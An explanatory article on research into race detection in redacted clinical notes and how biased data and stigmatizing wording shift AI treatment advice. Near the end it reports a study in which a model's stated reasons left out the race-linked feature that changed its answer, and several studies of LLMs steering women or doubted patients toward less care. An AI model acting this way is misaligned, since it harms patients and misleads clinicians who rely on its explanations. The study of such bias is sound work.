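# Marzyeh Ghassemi on race in clinical notes: what models detect after redaction and how it affects their recommendations

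## The 2022 study and the idea it tested

Machine-learning models can often predict whether a patient is Black or White from clinical notes, the free text that nurses and doctors write in a patient's record, even after researchers delete the words that name race. Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022) reported this in *Write It Like You See It*, using notes from two large American hospitals. They found that physicians mostly could not predict race from such notes. When they trained a model on simulated treatment decisions that favored White patients, the model repeated part of the bias, even though its inputs did not name race.

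Marzyeh Ghassemi, listed last of the paper's nine authors, is the senior author, which in this field usually means the head of the research group behind the work. She is an associate professor of computer science and medical engineering at MIT and leads Healthy ML, a group that aims to develop "robust, private and fair" machine learning for health. The first author, Hammaad Adam, was an MIT student at the time, and MIT News credited Adam with leading the project in *Artificial intelligence predicts patients’ race from their medical images*. The other authors include Kenrick Cato of Columbia's nursing school, the physician Leo Anthony Celi and several researchers at IBM.

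Ghassemi came to the subject late in her doctorate. She had been writing papers on predicting patients' outcomes and had always measured her models' performance across all patients together. Then a member of her dissertation committee asked whether she had ever checked it for different groups. When she did, she found that the models often did worse for some groups, including Black women. She told Nadis (2022), in *The downside of machine learning in health care*, that she had not previously realized that "health disparities would translate directly to model disparities".

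### Fairness by leaving race out

An obvious way to stop a model from treating patients differently by race is to keep race out of its inputs. Computer scientists often call this "fairness through unawareness". The reasoning is that a model computes its output from its inputs, so it can't respond to something that isn't among them.

That reasoning does show that two patients with identical records will get identical recommendations, whatever their race. But Black and White patients may still get different recommendations on average, because their records differ and the model can respond to any of the differences. With free text, the guarantee almost never applies, since hardly any two patients have the same notes.

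The differences that matter most here are proxies, which are words or facts that do not state race but tend to go with it. For example, if most of a hospital's patients with a certain telephone area code are Black, a model that receives the code can use it to roughly predict race, even though nobody meant to supply that information.

Health care already had a well-known case of a race-blind algorithm with racially unequal results. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial product that health systems used to select patients for extra help with complicated illnesses. Its developer had left race out of the algorithm, which used a year of insurance claims, with each patient's age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, to predict the patient's costs for the following year. Health systems treated high predicted cost as a sign of high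 need, and patients above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for the extra help.

At that cutoff, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. The algorithm predicted cost about equally accurately for both groups, but the error lay in using cost as a measure of need. Black patients generated about $1,800 less in medical costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they faced more obstacles to getting care. Ranking patients by predicted cost therefore understated Black patients' need. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that correcting this would have raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

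Adam and colleagues cite this as a case of a model that inferred race from correlated attributes, whereas Obermeyer and colleagues attributed the bias to the choice of target. The algorithm could have produced it without inferring anyone's race, since low spending in one year is a decent predictor of low spending in the next. The researchers also trained new algorithms on different targets, all without race as an input. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up. The manufacturer later worked with the researchers on a target that combined cost and health, which cut the bias by 86% on one measure, as Chicago Booth reported in *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*.

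Leaving race out of a model can fail because the remaining inputs reveal race, or because the outcome the model learns to predict is already unequal. Both are concerns when a model is meant to learn treatment decisions from clinical notes. Abdalla, James and colleagues (2026), in *The subtleties of abolishing "race correction" in clinical artificial intelligence*, warn that removing race from a model is not enough, because historically biased data still influence it.

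### Earlier attempts to predict race

Most of the research on this question measures success by AUC, short for "area under the curve". Here it is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen Black patient as more likely to be Black than a randomly chosen White patient. Suppose a model gives two Black patients scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two White patients 0.6 and 0.2. The Black patient has the higher score in three of the four possible Black-White pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. Plain accuracy would be misleading because, in a hospital where 90% of patients are White, a model that always answers "White" is right 90% of the time even though its AUC is 0.5.

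Before 2022, the evidence from notes suggested that race was hard to detect. In *What's in a Note?* (2018), Boag, Doss and colleagues tried to predict several facts about intensive care patients from their notes at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Their best model distinguished men from women with an AUC of 0.91, but White patients from all others with an AUC of only 0.62. They concluded that predicting ethnicity from notes was an "inherently difficult challenge", largely because the notes seldom mention it.

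Adam and colleagues attribute the low score of 0.62 to grouping together all patients who are not White, a very mixed population that few words will mark as a whole. This seems right, but the way Boag and colleagues filtered the notes is another likely cause. They used at most 24 notes per patient and kept only 20 words from each, chosen because they were frequent in that note and rare elsewhere. They acknowledged that this filter discards commonly recorded information. Redaction, meaning the deletion of words that state a sensitive attribute, can't explain the low score, because their preparation of the text had no step for removing words about race. The score reflects the limited selection of words more than the content of the full notes.

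In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, including Ghassemi and Celi, trained models to predict from medical images whether patients were Asian, Black or White. Radiologists generally regard this task as almost impossible, but the models' AUCs on X-rays ranged from 0.91 to 0.99 and stayed high on images from hospitals that had supplied no training data.

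The team then looked for an explanation and didn't find one. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and diagnoses gave 0.61 at best. A model that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached at most 0.65. The researchers also filtered X-rays until the radiologists on the team could no longer recognize them as X-rays, and models trained on the filtered images still predicted race well. Ghassemi told MIT News that the researchers "could not come anywhere close to identifying a good proxy for this task". She found the result concerning because abilities beyond human ones are generally harder to control and regulate.

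Gichoya and colleagues concluded that making a model "colorblind" by removing the features that encode race could be impossible in medical imaging. They wrote that the ability to predict race was not in itself the problem, and that their study had not established any new gap in how well models serve different groups. Obermeyer told MIT News that the ability can be dangerous, but that algorithms can also counter bias. For example, a model that learned from patients' own reports of knee pain found causes in X-rays that radiologists had missed, disproportionately in Black patients.

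Notes are easier to investigate than X-rays in one respect, because researchers can see which words a model relies on and ask why those words differ between patients.

### The notes and the patients

Adam and colleagues used notes from Beth Israel and from Columbia University Medical Center in New York. The Beth Israel notes come from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care records that many studies of clinical text use as their only source. The Columbia notes are private.

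| | Beth Israel (MIMIC-III) | Columbia |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients | 28,032 | 29,807 |
| Notes | 668,768 | 3,554,802 |
| Notes per patient (average) | about 24 | about 119 |
| Black patients | 2,833 (10%) | 5,883 (20%) |
| Infants under one year | 5,495 (20%) | 3,728 (13%) |
| Patients with public insurance | 54% | 64% |

These were mainly nursing notes, such as updates on a patient's progress. The team included adults and newborns in intensive care, and kept only the first hospital stay for each patient. For the correct answer, it used the race listed as self-reported in each patient's hospital record. Newborns made up a fifth of the Beth Israel patients, and a parent or staff member presumably reported their race.

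The team left out everyone whose record gave a race other than Black or White, because those groups were smaller. This avoided the mixed category that probably hurt the 2018 attempt, but it also means the study has no results for Asian patients or anyone else outside the two groups.

Another difference between the two sets of notes affected the redaction. The makers of MIMIC-III de-identified its notes by removing names, addresses and other details that could identify a patient. De-identification is meant to protect privacy rather than hide race, but it also removes some clues to race, such as where a patient lives. The Columbia notes still contained such details.

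### Deleting race from the notes

The researchers used a model to find candidates for the list of forbidden words rather than writing the list from memory. They first turned each note into a bag of words, which records how often each word appears but ignores word order. "Pain but no rash" and "rash but no pain" therefore have the same bag of words.

Next they trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier, to predict race from these word counts. The model gives each word a coefficient whose sign shows which race the word points to and whose size shows how strongly. The researchers read through the most predictive words for each race and picked out those that could explicitly state it. These were "African-American", "African", "Black" and "Creole" for Black patients, and "Caucasian" and "White" for White patients.

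A search program then deleted these terms from all the notes, regardless of capitalization or hyphenation. It would also have removed the "white" from "white blood cells". At Columbia, the team also deleted area codes, neighborhoods and hospitals that had been strong proxies for race. That list has eight numbers, including 718 and 347, and thirteen names, such as "harlem", "brooklyn", "jamaica" and "zaire".

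The method is better than guesswork because it catches terms that matter in these hospitals and that an outsider might not think of. But it depends on people reading the top of a ranked list and judging which terms count as naming race. They could miss a rare term far down the list, and others could dispute their judgments.

Many words that predicted race remained after the redaction. At Columbia, "baptist" and "bible" were still among the strongest predictors of Black race, and "kosher", "hebrew" and "russian" among the strongest predictors of White race. "Russian" was a strong predictor at Beth Israel too. It is hard to see why "Creole" was removed and "russian" was not, since either word in a hospital note may simply record a patient's language. "Kosher" arguably should have been removed too, since "harlem" was.

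One word that remained after redaction was "mongolian". A "Mongolian spot" is a bluish birthmark, usually on the lower back, that is much more common in babies with darker skin, and nurses note it when they examine a newborn. In the Beth Israel notes, "mongolian" had by far the largest coefficient of any word associated with Black race. Deciding whether to redact such a word is hard because it records a legitimate clinical observation but also comes close to describing skin color.

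In this study, "redacted" therefore means only that the six listed terms for race were removed from the notes, along with some geography from the Columbia notes. An attentive human reader could still find hints of race in what remained. If the models had depended on "kosher" and "mongolian" alone, the study would have shown only that the word list was too short, a much smaller finding than the one the team reported.

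## What models and physicians could tell from redacted notes

### How well the models predicted race

Adam and colleagues trained four models to predict patients' race from the redacted notes, and the best one reached an AUC of 0.83 at Beth Israel and 0.78 at Columbia. When they also removed the 25 most predictive words for each race from the Beth Israel notes, the AUC was still 0.73, so the models did not depend on a handful of leftover clues such as "mongolian" and "kosher".

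Three of the models used word counts from each patient's notes, which the researchers had joined into one text. The first was a logistic regression with a penalty that sets the coefficients of less useful words to zero. The second, xgBoost, builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones, so it can use combinations of words that a logistic regression would treat separately. The third, an ensemble, combined the predictions of the other two. At Beth Israel, the logistic regression had an AUC of 0.78, xgBoost 0.81 and the ensemble 0.83. Counting pairs of neighboring words as well as single words did not change the ensemble's score.

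The fourth model, SciBERT, is a language model trained on scientific abstracts. It accounts for word order but can process only 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, so the researchers had it classify each note separately. They counted a patient as predicted Black if SciBERT classified even one note as a Black patient's. This rule is crude, since with 24 notes per patient, a model that wrongly labeled 5% of White patients' notes at random would mislabel about 70% of White patients. The team also couldn't run SciBERT at Columbia, because the private notes there had to stay on a server without a graphics processor. The ensemble beat SciBERT, but this is weak evidence that language models are worse at the task, and a better one might well exceed 0.83.

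For each test, the researchers trained the models on a random 70% of the patients and measured the AUC on the other 30%. They did this ten times with different random splits and averaged the results, which barely varied.

An AUC of 0.83 measures how well the model ranks patients, not the percentage it labels correctly. Labeling individual patients requires a cutoff. Suppose there are 100 Black and 900 White patients, the mix at Beth Israel, and the scores in each group follow bell curves of equal width. A cutoff that correctly flags 75 of the Black patients would also wrongly flag about 225 of the White patients. The model would then be right about 75% of all patients, but three quarters of those it flagged as Black would be White. It would be poor at identifying individuals, though its scores would still differ clearly between the groups on average.

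The ensemble's AUC was above 0.7 for every illness and ward that the researchers checked:

| Patients | Beth Israel | Columbia |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| With diabetes | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| With hypertension | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| With chronic lung disease | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| With obesity | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Medical intensive care | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Surgical intensive care | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Coronary care | 0.83 | 0.82 |
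| Newborn intensive care | 0.81 | 0.71 |

Every patient in the diabetes row has diabetes, so the model can't be distinguishing Black from White patients there just by detecting the disease. Mentions of Mongolian spots, which nurses look for in newborns, can't be the only clue either, because the scores were as high on Beth Israel's adult wards as in its newborn unit.

In a stricter test, the researchers removed words directly. Removing the common words about skin lowered the AUC at Beth Israel from 0.83 to 0.76, and removing the top 25 words for each race lowered it to 0.73. Many of the top words describe skin, so skin words probably account for much of the second drop too. The researchers ran these tests only on the Beth Israel notes, so it is unclear how much the Columbia result depends on words like "baptist" and "kosher".

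Later researchers have found the same kind of signal in much narrower material. In *Machine learning data sources in pediatric sleep research*, a model predicted children's race or ethnicity with an average AUC of 0.72 using only the sleep-related keywords in their primary care notes. In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) studied two large language models (LLMs) as they processed discharge summaries from MIMIC-III, using a sparse autoencoder to break each model's internal activity into separate features. The feature most associated with Black patients gave an AUC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger. Only 4.3% of the summaries mentioned race, too few to explain those scores. The feature responded to "African American", but also to pregnancy-related high blood pressure, cocaine use and incarceration.

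Clues to a patient's race can also remain after text is rewritten. *Vectors Are Not Neutral* (2026) reports that a simple word-based classifier predicted race better than chance from clinical summaries written by LLMs, even though most of the models rarely mentioned race.

### Which words differed

The predictive words in the 2022 study fall roughly into four groups.

Some name illnesses. "Sickle", "asthma" and "htn" (hypertension) pointed to Black patients at both hospitals, and "hypothyroidism" pointed to White patients at Columbia.

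Other predictive words describe skin: "reddened", "pale" and "ecchymotic" (bruised) predicted White race at both hospitals, and "reddened" was the strongest such predictor at Beth Israel.

A third group concerns family and religion. At Beth Israel, "husband" was associated with White patients. When the researchers looked only at married women, the word appeared in the notes of 64% of the White women and 50% of the Black women, while "family members" appeared in 14% and 22%. Marriage rates can't explain these gaps. Perhaps husbands visited at different rates, or nurses more often wrote "family members" when a Black woman's husband was in the room.

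The last group contains words that may express a judgment of the patient. "Difficult" appeared in the Beth Israel notes of 27.9% of Black patients and 24.9% of White patients, but the word often doesn't describe the patient's character. For example, a "difficult stick" is a patient whose veins are hard to get a needle into, and that phrase was more than twice as common for Black patients (2.4% against 1.1%).

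Adam and colleagues found it more concerning that "very difficult" appeared more often in Black patients' notes than in White patients' notes (4.9% against 3.9%). But their own counts weaken this example, because the longer phrase "very difficult to", as in "very difficult to wake", accounts for nearly all of the gap. Without the patients whose notes contain that phrase, "very difficult" appears for about 1.7% of Black patients and 1.6% of White patients.

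The word "demanding" is better evidence because it is hard to read as a clinical observation. At Columbia, it appeared in the notes of 1.2% of Black patients and 0.5% of White patients. These are small numbers, roughly 70 Black and 120 White patients.

SciBERT also seemed to associate praise with White patients. In one example, it correctly classified part of a note as being about a Black patient, but changed its prediction to White after the researchers added a sentence describing family as "loving and caring". The researchers report several such cases but not how often similar additions left the prediction unchanged.

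To look beyond single words, the team ran a topic model, which groups words that tend to occur together and estimates whether each group appears more often in notes about patients of one race. It mostly confirmed the differences in illness and skin, but also showed that nurses wrote about anxiety and similar conditions more often for White patients.

### Why the words might differ

If notes mention bruises less often for Black patients, those patients may have had fewer bruises, or nurses may have missed bruises that are harder to see on darker skin. Nurses may also have seen the bruises but taken less trouble to record them because of their attitude to the patient. The study compared notes with recorded race and had no independent skin examinations, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

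Some words fairly clearly reflect a real difference in disease, since sickle cell disease is more common in Black patients. For skin, Adam and colleagues suspect that nurses miss some bruises and rashes on Black patients. They argue that there is no clinical reason for these to be rarer in Black patients, and they cite reviews showing that dermatology textbooks contain few pictures of darker skin, but they acknowledge that their analysis doesn't establish that nurses missed anything. Some of the gap may come from word choice, because an injury that looks red on pale skin may not look red on dark skin, and a nurse who noticed it might reasonably describe it differently.

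Measuring devices can have a similar problem. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in vital signs?*, tried to predict race from heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and oxygen saturation. They used American intensive care records and matched 844 Black patients with 844 White patients by age, sex, diagnosis and severity of illness. Their best model had an AUC of 0.74, though it was no better than guessing among patients with heart failure.

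The most informative measurement about race was oxygen saturation from a pulse oximeter, a clip-on sensor whose readings are affected by skin color. In models that left out blood pressure, oximeter readings gave an AUC of 0.72, while oxygen readings from a line in an artery gave 0.60. With only invasive measurements, the AUC was still 0.64, and the researchers could not find the source of the remaining signal. Word choice can't explain these results, so race can be detectable in medical data without any prejudice in how staff write, although that doesn't rule out prejudice in notes.

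The best evidence on attitude comes from audits that look for specific language and adjust for other differences between patients. *Negative Patient Descriptors* (Sun, Oliwa and colleagues, 2022), which Adam and colleagues cite, examined about 40,000 admission-style notes from a Chicago medical center. Sun and colleagues trained a model to recognize when words such as "noncompliant" or "agitated" described a patient negatively and to ignore uses like "non-compliant balloon", a distinction that a bag-of-words model can't make. After adjustment for factors such as age, insurance and illness, the odds of a negative description were 2.54 times as high for Black patients as for White patients. Sun and colleagues caution that this need not reflect the prejudice of individual clinicians. For example, a patient who can't afford a drug may be recorded as "noncompliant".

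The largest audit is from Johns Hopkins. In *Racial bias in clinician assessment of patient credibility*, Beach, Harrigian and colleagues (2025) searched 13 million notes for language that casts doubt on what patients say, such as "claims", "insists" and "poor historian", meaning someone who gives an unreliable account of their illness. The odds of such language were 55% higher for Black than for White patients before adjustment and 29% higher after adjusting for demographics, mental illness, substance use and the clinical setting. Black patients were also less likely to be described as a "good historian".

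Terms for drug-seeking, however, were less common in Black patients' notes, and Beach and colleagues suspect that clinicians avoid them because they know the stereotype. "Poor historian" is ambiguous because it may reflect a clinician's own failure to communicate with the patient. Their data exclude nursing notes, which at Johns Hopkins are mostly templates, so the result doesn't apply directly to the notes in the 2022 study.

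*Half the picture* (Penn and Newman-Griffis, 2022) suggests caution about treating word patterns as evidence of bias. The study found racial differences in emotional tone in the MIMIC-III notes, but partly because its software mistook ordinary medical vocabulary for emotional language. It also found fewer mentions of opioids for Black patients, which could reflect unequal access to the drugs as well as clinicians' bias.

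Cobert, Mills and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in ICU Notes Using Word-Embedding Neural Network Models*, measured how similar the contexts of racial terms were to those of stigmatizing words. In Beth Israel notes from 2001 to 2012, terms for Black patients were closer to words about violence than terms for White patients were. In San Francisco notes from 2012 to 2022, the opposite was true. Either the place or the period could explain the difference, but a finding from Beth Israel can't be generalized to all American hospitals.

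The audits make it likely that attitudes affect some notes, but attitude isn't a good explanation for an AUC of 0.83. Beach and colleagues found doubting language in only 0.82% of notes, and "demanding" was rare at Columbia. Words that appear for so few patients can't do much to distinguish thousands of Black patients from White patients. Mentions of illness, skin and family probably contribute far more.

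An experiment in which clinicians write notes on patients who differ only in race could separate the explanations better. Fairfax and Wilder (2026) use a design like this in *Race and gender disparities in mental health documentation in primary care*, comparing notes written after watching videos of patients whose apparent race and gender vary.

### What physicians could tell

Adam and colleagues also asked 42 physicians to guess patients' race. The researchers chose physicians because doctors are used to reading nursing notes but don't write them. Each physician read the same ten notes from Beth Israel, five about Black patients and five about White patients. For each note, the physicians chose a race and rated their confidence from 1 (a complete guess) to 5.

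The physicians were right 54% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and they barely agreed with each other. They identified 70% of the White patients but only 37% of the Black patients, because they answered "White" about two thirds of the time. Defaulting to "White" would be sensible in a hospital where most patients are White, but it doesn't improve accuracy on a balanced set of notes. The physicians called about 75% of their answers complete guesses. When they said they had "some idea", they were right only 40% of the time, though they gave just 43 such answers.

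The physicians' 54% and the model's 0.83 can't be used to show that models are far better than doctors at identifying race from redacted notes. One figure is an accuracy and the other an AUC, and the researchers chose the ten notes partly by how well the model had done on them. It had predicted race correctly for four and incorrectly for four, and had been unsure about the other two. On these notes, the model would therefore be expected to score about five out of ten, slightly below the physicians' average of 5.4. Adam and colleagues don't report this comparison, but it follows from how they selected the notes.

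The models in the main test had other advantages. The word-count models used all of a patient's notes, while the physicians read one. The models were also trained on nearly 20,000 patients whose race was given, whereas the paper mentions no practice round or feedback for the physicians. Ten notes are also a small sample of what nurses write, however many physicians read them. A fair comparison would give both sides the same randomly chosen patients and the same amount of text.

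The survey is still good evidence that physicians usually can't tell a patient's race from one redacted note of this kind. Adam and colleagues go further, arguing that even if software perfectly highlighted the words behind a model's recommendation, experts couldn't judge whether those words conveyed race. The survey didn't test that. A physician who saw "sickle" highlighted would probably recognize the connection to race at once, but might well miss it for "reddened" or "husband".

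### Predicting race on purpose

Some researchers want to use models' ability to predict race. Hospital records often lack a patient's race or have it wrong, which makes it hard to check whether a model or a hospital treats groups equally. A team led by Rawan Abulibdeh at Toronto's University Health Network (UHN) therefore tested how well language models could infer race from clinical notes, in a study published in February 2026. The study didn't test redaction, because its aim was to recover race from whatever clinicians had written.

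According to UHN's *Building Fairer AI for Health Care*, the most accurate and fairest model followed the structure of medical records and processed sentences as parts of notes, not as one continuous text. The researchers also trained models with a penalty for making more errors on some racial groups than on others. This reduced the disparities for some models but made others less accurate.

*Why fairness in clinical language models is an alignment problem*, a post from the team, argues for recording or inferring race because otherwise disparities go unmeasured and nobody can be held to account for them. It also acknowledges that software which assigns people a race could reinforce the mistaken idea, which has a long history in medicine, that race is a biological fact. Velichkovska and colleagues also favor using race data to audit algorithms, because removing the information that reveals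 race would mean removing vital signs, which doctors need.

The argument for using inferred race in audits is strongest when the alternative is no audit. Self-reported race is better when available, because errors in inferred race may be more common for some patients than others. Abulibdeh's team found that their models' errors tracked differences in what clinicians had written about patients and how explicitly they had written it. An audit based on inferred race could therefore be least reliable for patients with the poorest documentation of their care.

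## From detectable race to unequal recommendations

### A simulation with biased treatment decisions

Adam and colleagues used a simulation to measure how much of the bias in treatment decisions a model would repeat, which they call bias propagation. They measured this by the recommendation gap, which is how much less often the model recommended a treatment for Black patients than for White patients.

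The researchers combined real clinical notes with invented treatment decisions. They used the redacted Beth Israel notes of all 2,014 Black adults in their data and of 2,014 White adults chosen at random. They assigned an imaginary condition (for example, acute pain) to a random half of the patients, so it was equally common in both groups. Patients with the condition were eligible for an imaginary treatment, such as a painkiller, which the researchers assigned more often to eligible White patients. At the lowest level of bias, 80% of eligible White patients and 70% of eligible Black patients received it.

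The researchers then trained a logistic regression on 80% of the patients to predict who received the treatment. Its inputs were whether the patient had the condition and the counts of 54,432 different words in the patient's notes. They tested it on the other 20% and ran the simulation 100 times at each level of bias from 10 to 50 percentage points. A 10-point gap in the training decisions produced a 3-point gap in the recommendations, and a 30-point gap produced one of nearly 10 points.

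### Why only part of the bias passes through

Race was the only thing in the notes connected to the treatment, so words more common in White patients' notes, such as "husband", were associated with slightly higher treatment rates. A model that learns these associations is in effect estimating how likely each patient is to be Black, even though it wasn't trained to predict race.

Call that estimate *q* and the gap in the training decisions *d*. If eligible White patients get the treatment 80% of the time and eligible Black patients get it *d* less often, the best prediction for a patient of uncertain race is 80% − *d* × *q*. With a gap of 10 points, an eligible patient with a *q* of 0.9 gets a score of 71%, and one with a *q* of 0.2 gets 78%. Averaging over each group gives:

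gap in average scores = *d* × (mean *q* for Black patients − mean *q* for White patients)

If the notes revealed race perfectly, *q* would be 1 for every Black patient and 0 for every White patient, and the whole gap would remain. If they revealed nothing about race, *q* would be 0.5 for everyone in this balanced sample, and the gap would disappear. An AUC of 0.8 implies a mean *q* of about 0.65 for Black patients and 0.35 for White patients, if scores follow bell curves. A 10-point gap would then shrink to 3 points, and a 30-point gap to 9. Adam and colleagues don't give the formula, but they also explain the smaller gap by the models' imperfect predictions of race.

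In this example, the model's scores are less unequal than the decisions it learned from, averaging 73.5% for Black patients and 76.5% for White patients. The model also shifts some of the disadvantage to White patients whose notes resemble those of Black patients. A White patient with a *q* of 0.7 scores 73%, while a Black patient with a *q* of 0.3 scores 77%.

The formula describes a model that has fully learned the pattern. The actual model had only about 1,600 eligible patients to learn from, so the formula explains the mechanism but doesn't reproduce the result.

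### Limits of the simulation

Adam and colleagues don't make clear how they turned the model's scores into recommendations, and the method could greatly affect the gap. In the example above, every eligible patient scores between 70% and 80%. With a cutoff of 50%, the model would recommend treatment to all of them, leaving no gap. With a cutoff of 75%, it would recommend treatment only to patients with a *q* below 0.5. At an AUC of 0.83, that would be roughly 75% of White patients and 25% of Black patients, a gap of 50 points. The reported figures look most like differences in average scores.

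It is also unclear whether the gap covers all patients or only eligible ones. If it covers all patients, and those without the condition never get the treatment, a 3-point gap overall means a gap of about 6 points among eligible patients. That is above the formula's maximum for notes that reveal race only this well, so it seems more likely that the gap covers only eligible patients.

A larger limitation is that no clinical detail in the notes affected who got the treatment. Real doctors respond to how sick a patient is, and a model trained on their decisions would learn mostly from that. The model could still reproduce a racial gap in those decisions, because race would help predict the ones that illness doesn't explain. But the simulation can't show how large the gap would be, or how to separate it from differences that are medically justified. "Asthma", for example, is both a clue to race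 and a good reason to prescribe an inhaler.

The researchers also didn't run the simulation on unredacted notes, so it doesn't show how much redaction helped. If the nursing notes rarely named race to begin with, the gap might have been almost the same without redaction.

Adam and colleagues concede that the result is "perhaps not surprising". Once notes predict race and treatment depends on race, some bias propagates almost automatically. By the simulation's rough estimate, real notes contained enough information about race to transmit about a third of the bias.

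In *The Pulse Of Ethical Machine Learning in Multimodal Health Data*, Ghassemi presented some related evidence from image models trained on real medical labels to predict disease. These models also encoded patients' demographic attributes. Stronger encoding was correlated with larger disparities between groups, but this doesn't establish that the encoding caused the disparities.

### How wording changes the advice of language models

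Hospitals usually don't train the large language models they use on their own treatment decisions. The models learn associations from the text they were trained on, so they can give unequal advice even where local doctors treat everyone alike. Researchers test for this by changing the text of a case while keeping the medical facts fixed.

In *The Medium is the Message*, a study from Ghassemi's group, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) did this with patients' messages. They used 61 cancer cases written by GPT-4 and 147 health questions from Reddit, leaving out conditions tied to one sex. They altered each message in nine ways. Two swapped or removed words that indicate gender, and two made the tone hesitant or "colorful". The others added exclamation marks, typos or extra spaces, or put the whole message in lowercase or capitals.

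GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3, and Palmyra-Med, a medical model, answered the messages. The researchers recorded whether each answer advised the patient to manage at home, to see a clinician, or to get a resource such as a lab test. Because an LLM may answer the same message differently each time, they subtracted the changes that appeared when they repeated the original message.

On average, an alteration changed the advice on managing at home about 7 percentage points more often than repetition did. Colorful language had the largest effect, at 13 points. The changes leaned toward less care. Advice to manage at home replaced advice against it about 5 points more often, and judged by clinicians' answers, it wrongly did so about 4 points more often. MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* describes a rise of 7 to 9 percent in suggestions to self-manage,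 but that range counts changes in both directions.

The models made about 7% more errors for female patients than for male patients after the researchers inserted extra spaces. Under most of the alterations, the models were also more likely to wrongly steer women away from seeing a clinician. When the researchers removed the gender words, similar gaps appeared between patients the models guessed were female and those they guessed were male. This result is the closest parallel to the notes study, because the difference remained without the explicit words.

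The study tested gender, not race, and used patients' messages rather than nurses' notes. One of the Llama models also wrote some of the alterations and classified all the answers, which could have introduced errors. Gourabathina and colleagues present their results as evidence that the models are brittle, and don't claim that any one alteration will reliably change the advice in a given direction.

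Ghassemi told MIT News that the work is "strong evidence that models must be audited before use in health care". She added that follow-up research had found LLMs to be fragile to changes that human clinicians are robust to.

That follow-up appears to be *The MedPerturb Dataset*, in which Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) compared four LLMs with human readers on 800 versions of medical cases. They found that the models were more sensitive to changes in gender and style, while the humans were more sensitive when an LLM rewrote a case as a conversation or summary. The human readers were 36 medical students, not practicing clinicians.

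*MedPerturb* also has a problem with its measure of stability, mutual information. This captures how well the answer to the original case predicts the answer to the altered one. It is low when answers flip at random, but also when a model answers almost every case the same way. A model that said "no" to every patient, before and after the change, would score zero despite being perfectly consistent. The LLMs hardly ever recommended self-management and nearly always recommended extra resources, so their low scores on those questions may partly reflect how uniform their answers were.

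### Stigmatizing language

Audits have found that Black patients' notes more often contain wording that casts doubt on the patient, which makes such wording the most relevant to racial gaps in care. In *Artificial Intolerance*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested how it affects nine leading models of early 2026, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The team includes Beach, who led the Johns Hopkins audit.

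Clinical experts wrote one neutral case each for sickle cell disease, obesity with knee pain, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia. They then replaced up to 21 phrases with versions that expressed doubt, blame or contempt. For example, a patient who "still has 10/10 pain" became one who "is insisting" on it. Vital signs and lab results stayed the same. The models chose among four treatment plans, which the researchers scored from 0 for the most dismissive to 100 for the most comprehensive.

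All nine models shifted toward recommending less intensive treatment when the notes contained stigmatizing language. A single stigmatizing sentence produced a significant shift, and more sentences produced larger ones. Expressions of doubt lowered treatment scores the most. The effects were largest for fibromyalgia, perhaps because no lab test can confirm it and the models had less objective evidence to offset the wording.

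The researchers also varied each patient's stated name, age, gender and, except in the sickle cell cases, race. These details affected the recommendations far less than the wording did. A test that only swaps "Black" for "White" could therefore find little bias in a model that still gives worse advice to patients whose clinicians doubted them.

The researchers tried two fixes, and only on the most affected model for each condition. More step-by-step reasoning reduced the effect but didn't eliminate it, and having the model first rewrite the note in neutral language worked less well.

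In this way, a model can contribute to unequal care without detecting race. If clinicians doubt Black patients more often and the model recommends less treatment for patients whom clinicians doubt, it will recommend less for Black patients on average. But the size of the gap is uncertain. Doubting language appeared in under 1% of the Johns Hopkins notes, so its effect on the average patient may be small even if it is serious for the patients concerned. The experiment also used invented cases, and a less intensive plan isn't always worse medicine. In the sickle cell case, for instance, the largest dose of a strong opioid received the top score.

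Models can still respond to stated race, and the direction of the effect varies. In *Disparity Laundering*, an October 2026 study by researchers at Drexel University and the University of Michigan, teams of LLMs judged the urgency of emergency cases. Adding the word "Black" raised the urgency rating in 57 of 60 runs and lowered it in none, according to SmarterArticles' *Medical AI Passed the Audit* (2026). The Financial Times story *AI medical tools downplay symptoms in women and ethnic minorities* describes an MIT study in which GPT-4 and other models responded with less compassion to Black and Asian people seeking mental health support. Commenting on that study, Ghassemi said that some patients could receive "much less supportive guidance based purely on their perceived race".

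### An internal feature linked to Black patients

Ahsan and Wallace studied what happens inside a model, which comparisons of its answers to different texts can't show. They used the internal feature associated with Black patients that they had found in two small Google models, the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2.

They gave the models 500 summaries of hospital stays and asked whether each patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. Then they artificially strengthened the feature and asked again. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 points in the larger. Strengthening features associated with White patients lowered the share by 1 point in the smaller model and raised it by 9 points in the larger.

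The researchers also asked the models for each patient's race and the reasons for their answers. When the researchers strengthened the feature, the smaller model labeled every patient Black and the larger one labeled 78% of them Black, yet race did not appear in either model's reasons. In one example, the answer changed from "no" to "yes", and the model gave stress, anxiety and psychiatric medication as its reasons. A doctor could not tell from that explanation that race had affected the answer.

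The experiment shows that the feature can change a model's output and that the model's stated reasons can omit this cause. It doesn't measure how biased the models are in normal use, because the large effects came from artificially strengthening the feature by a large amount. The effects may also partly reflect the feature's associations with cocaine use and incarceration, not just race.

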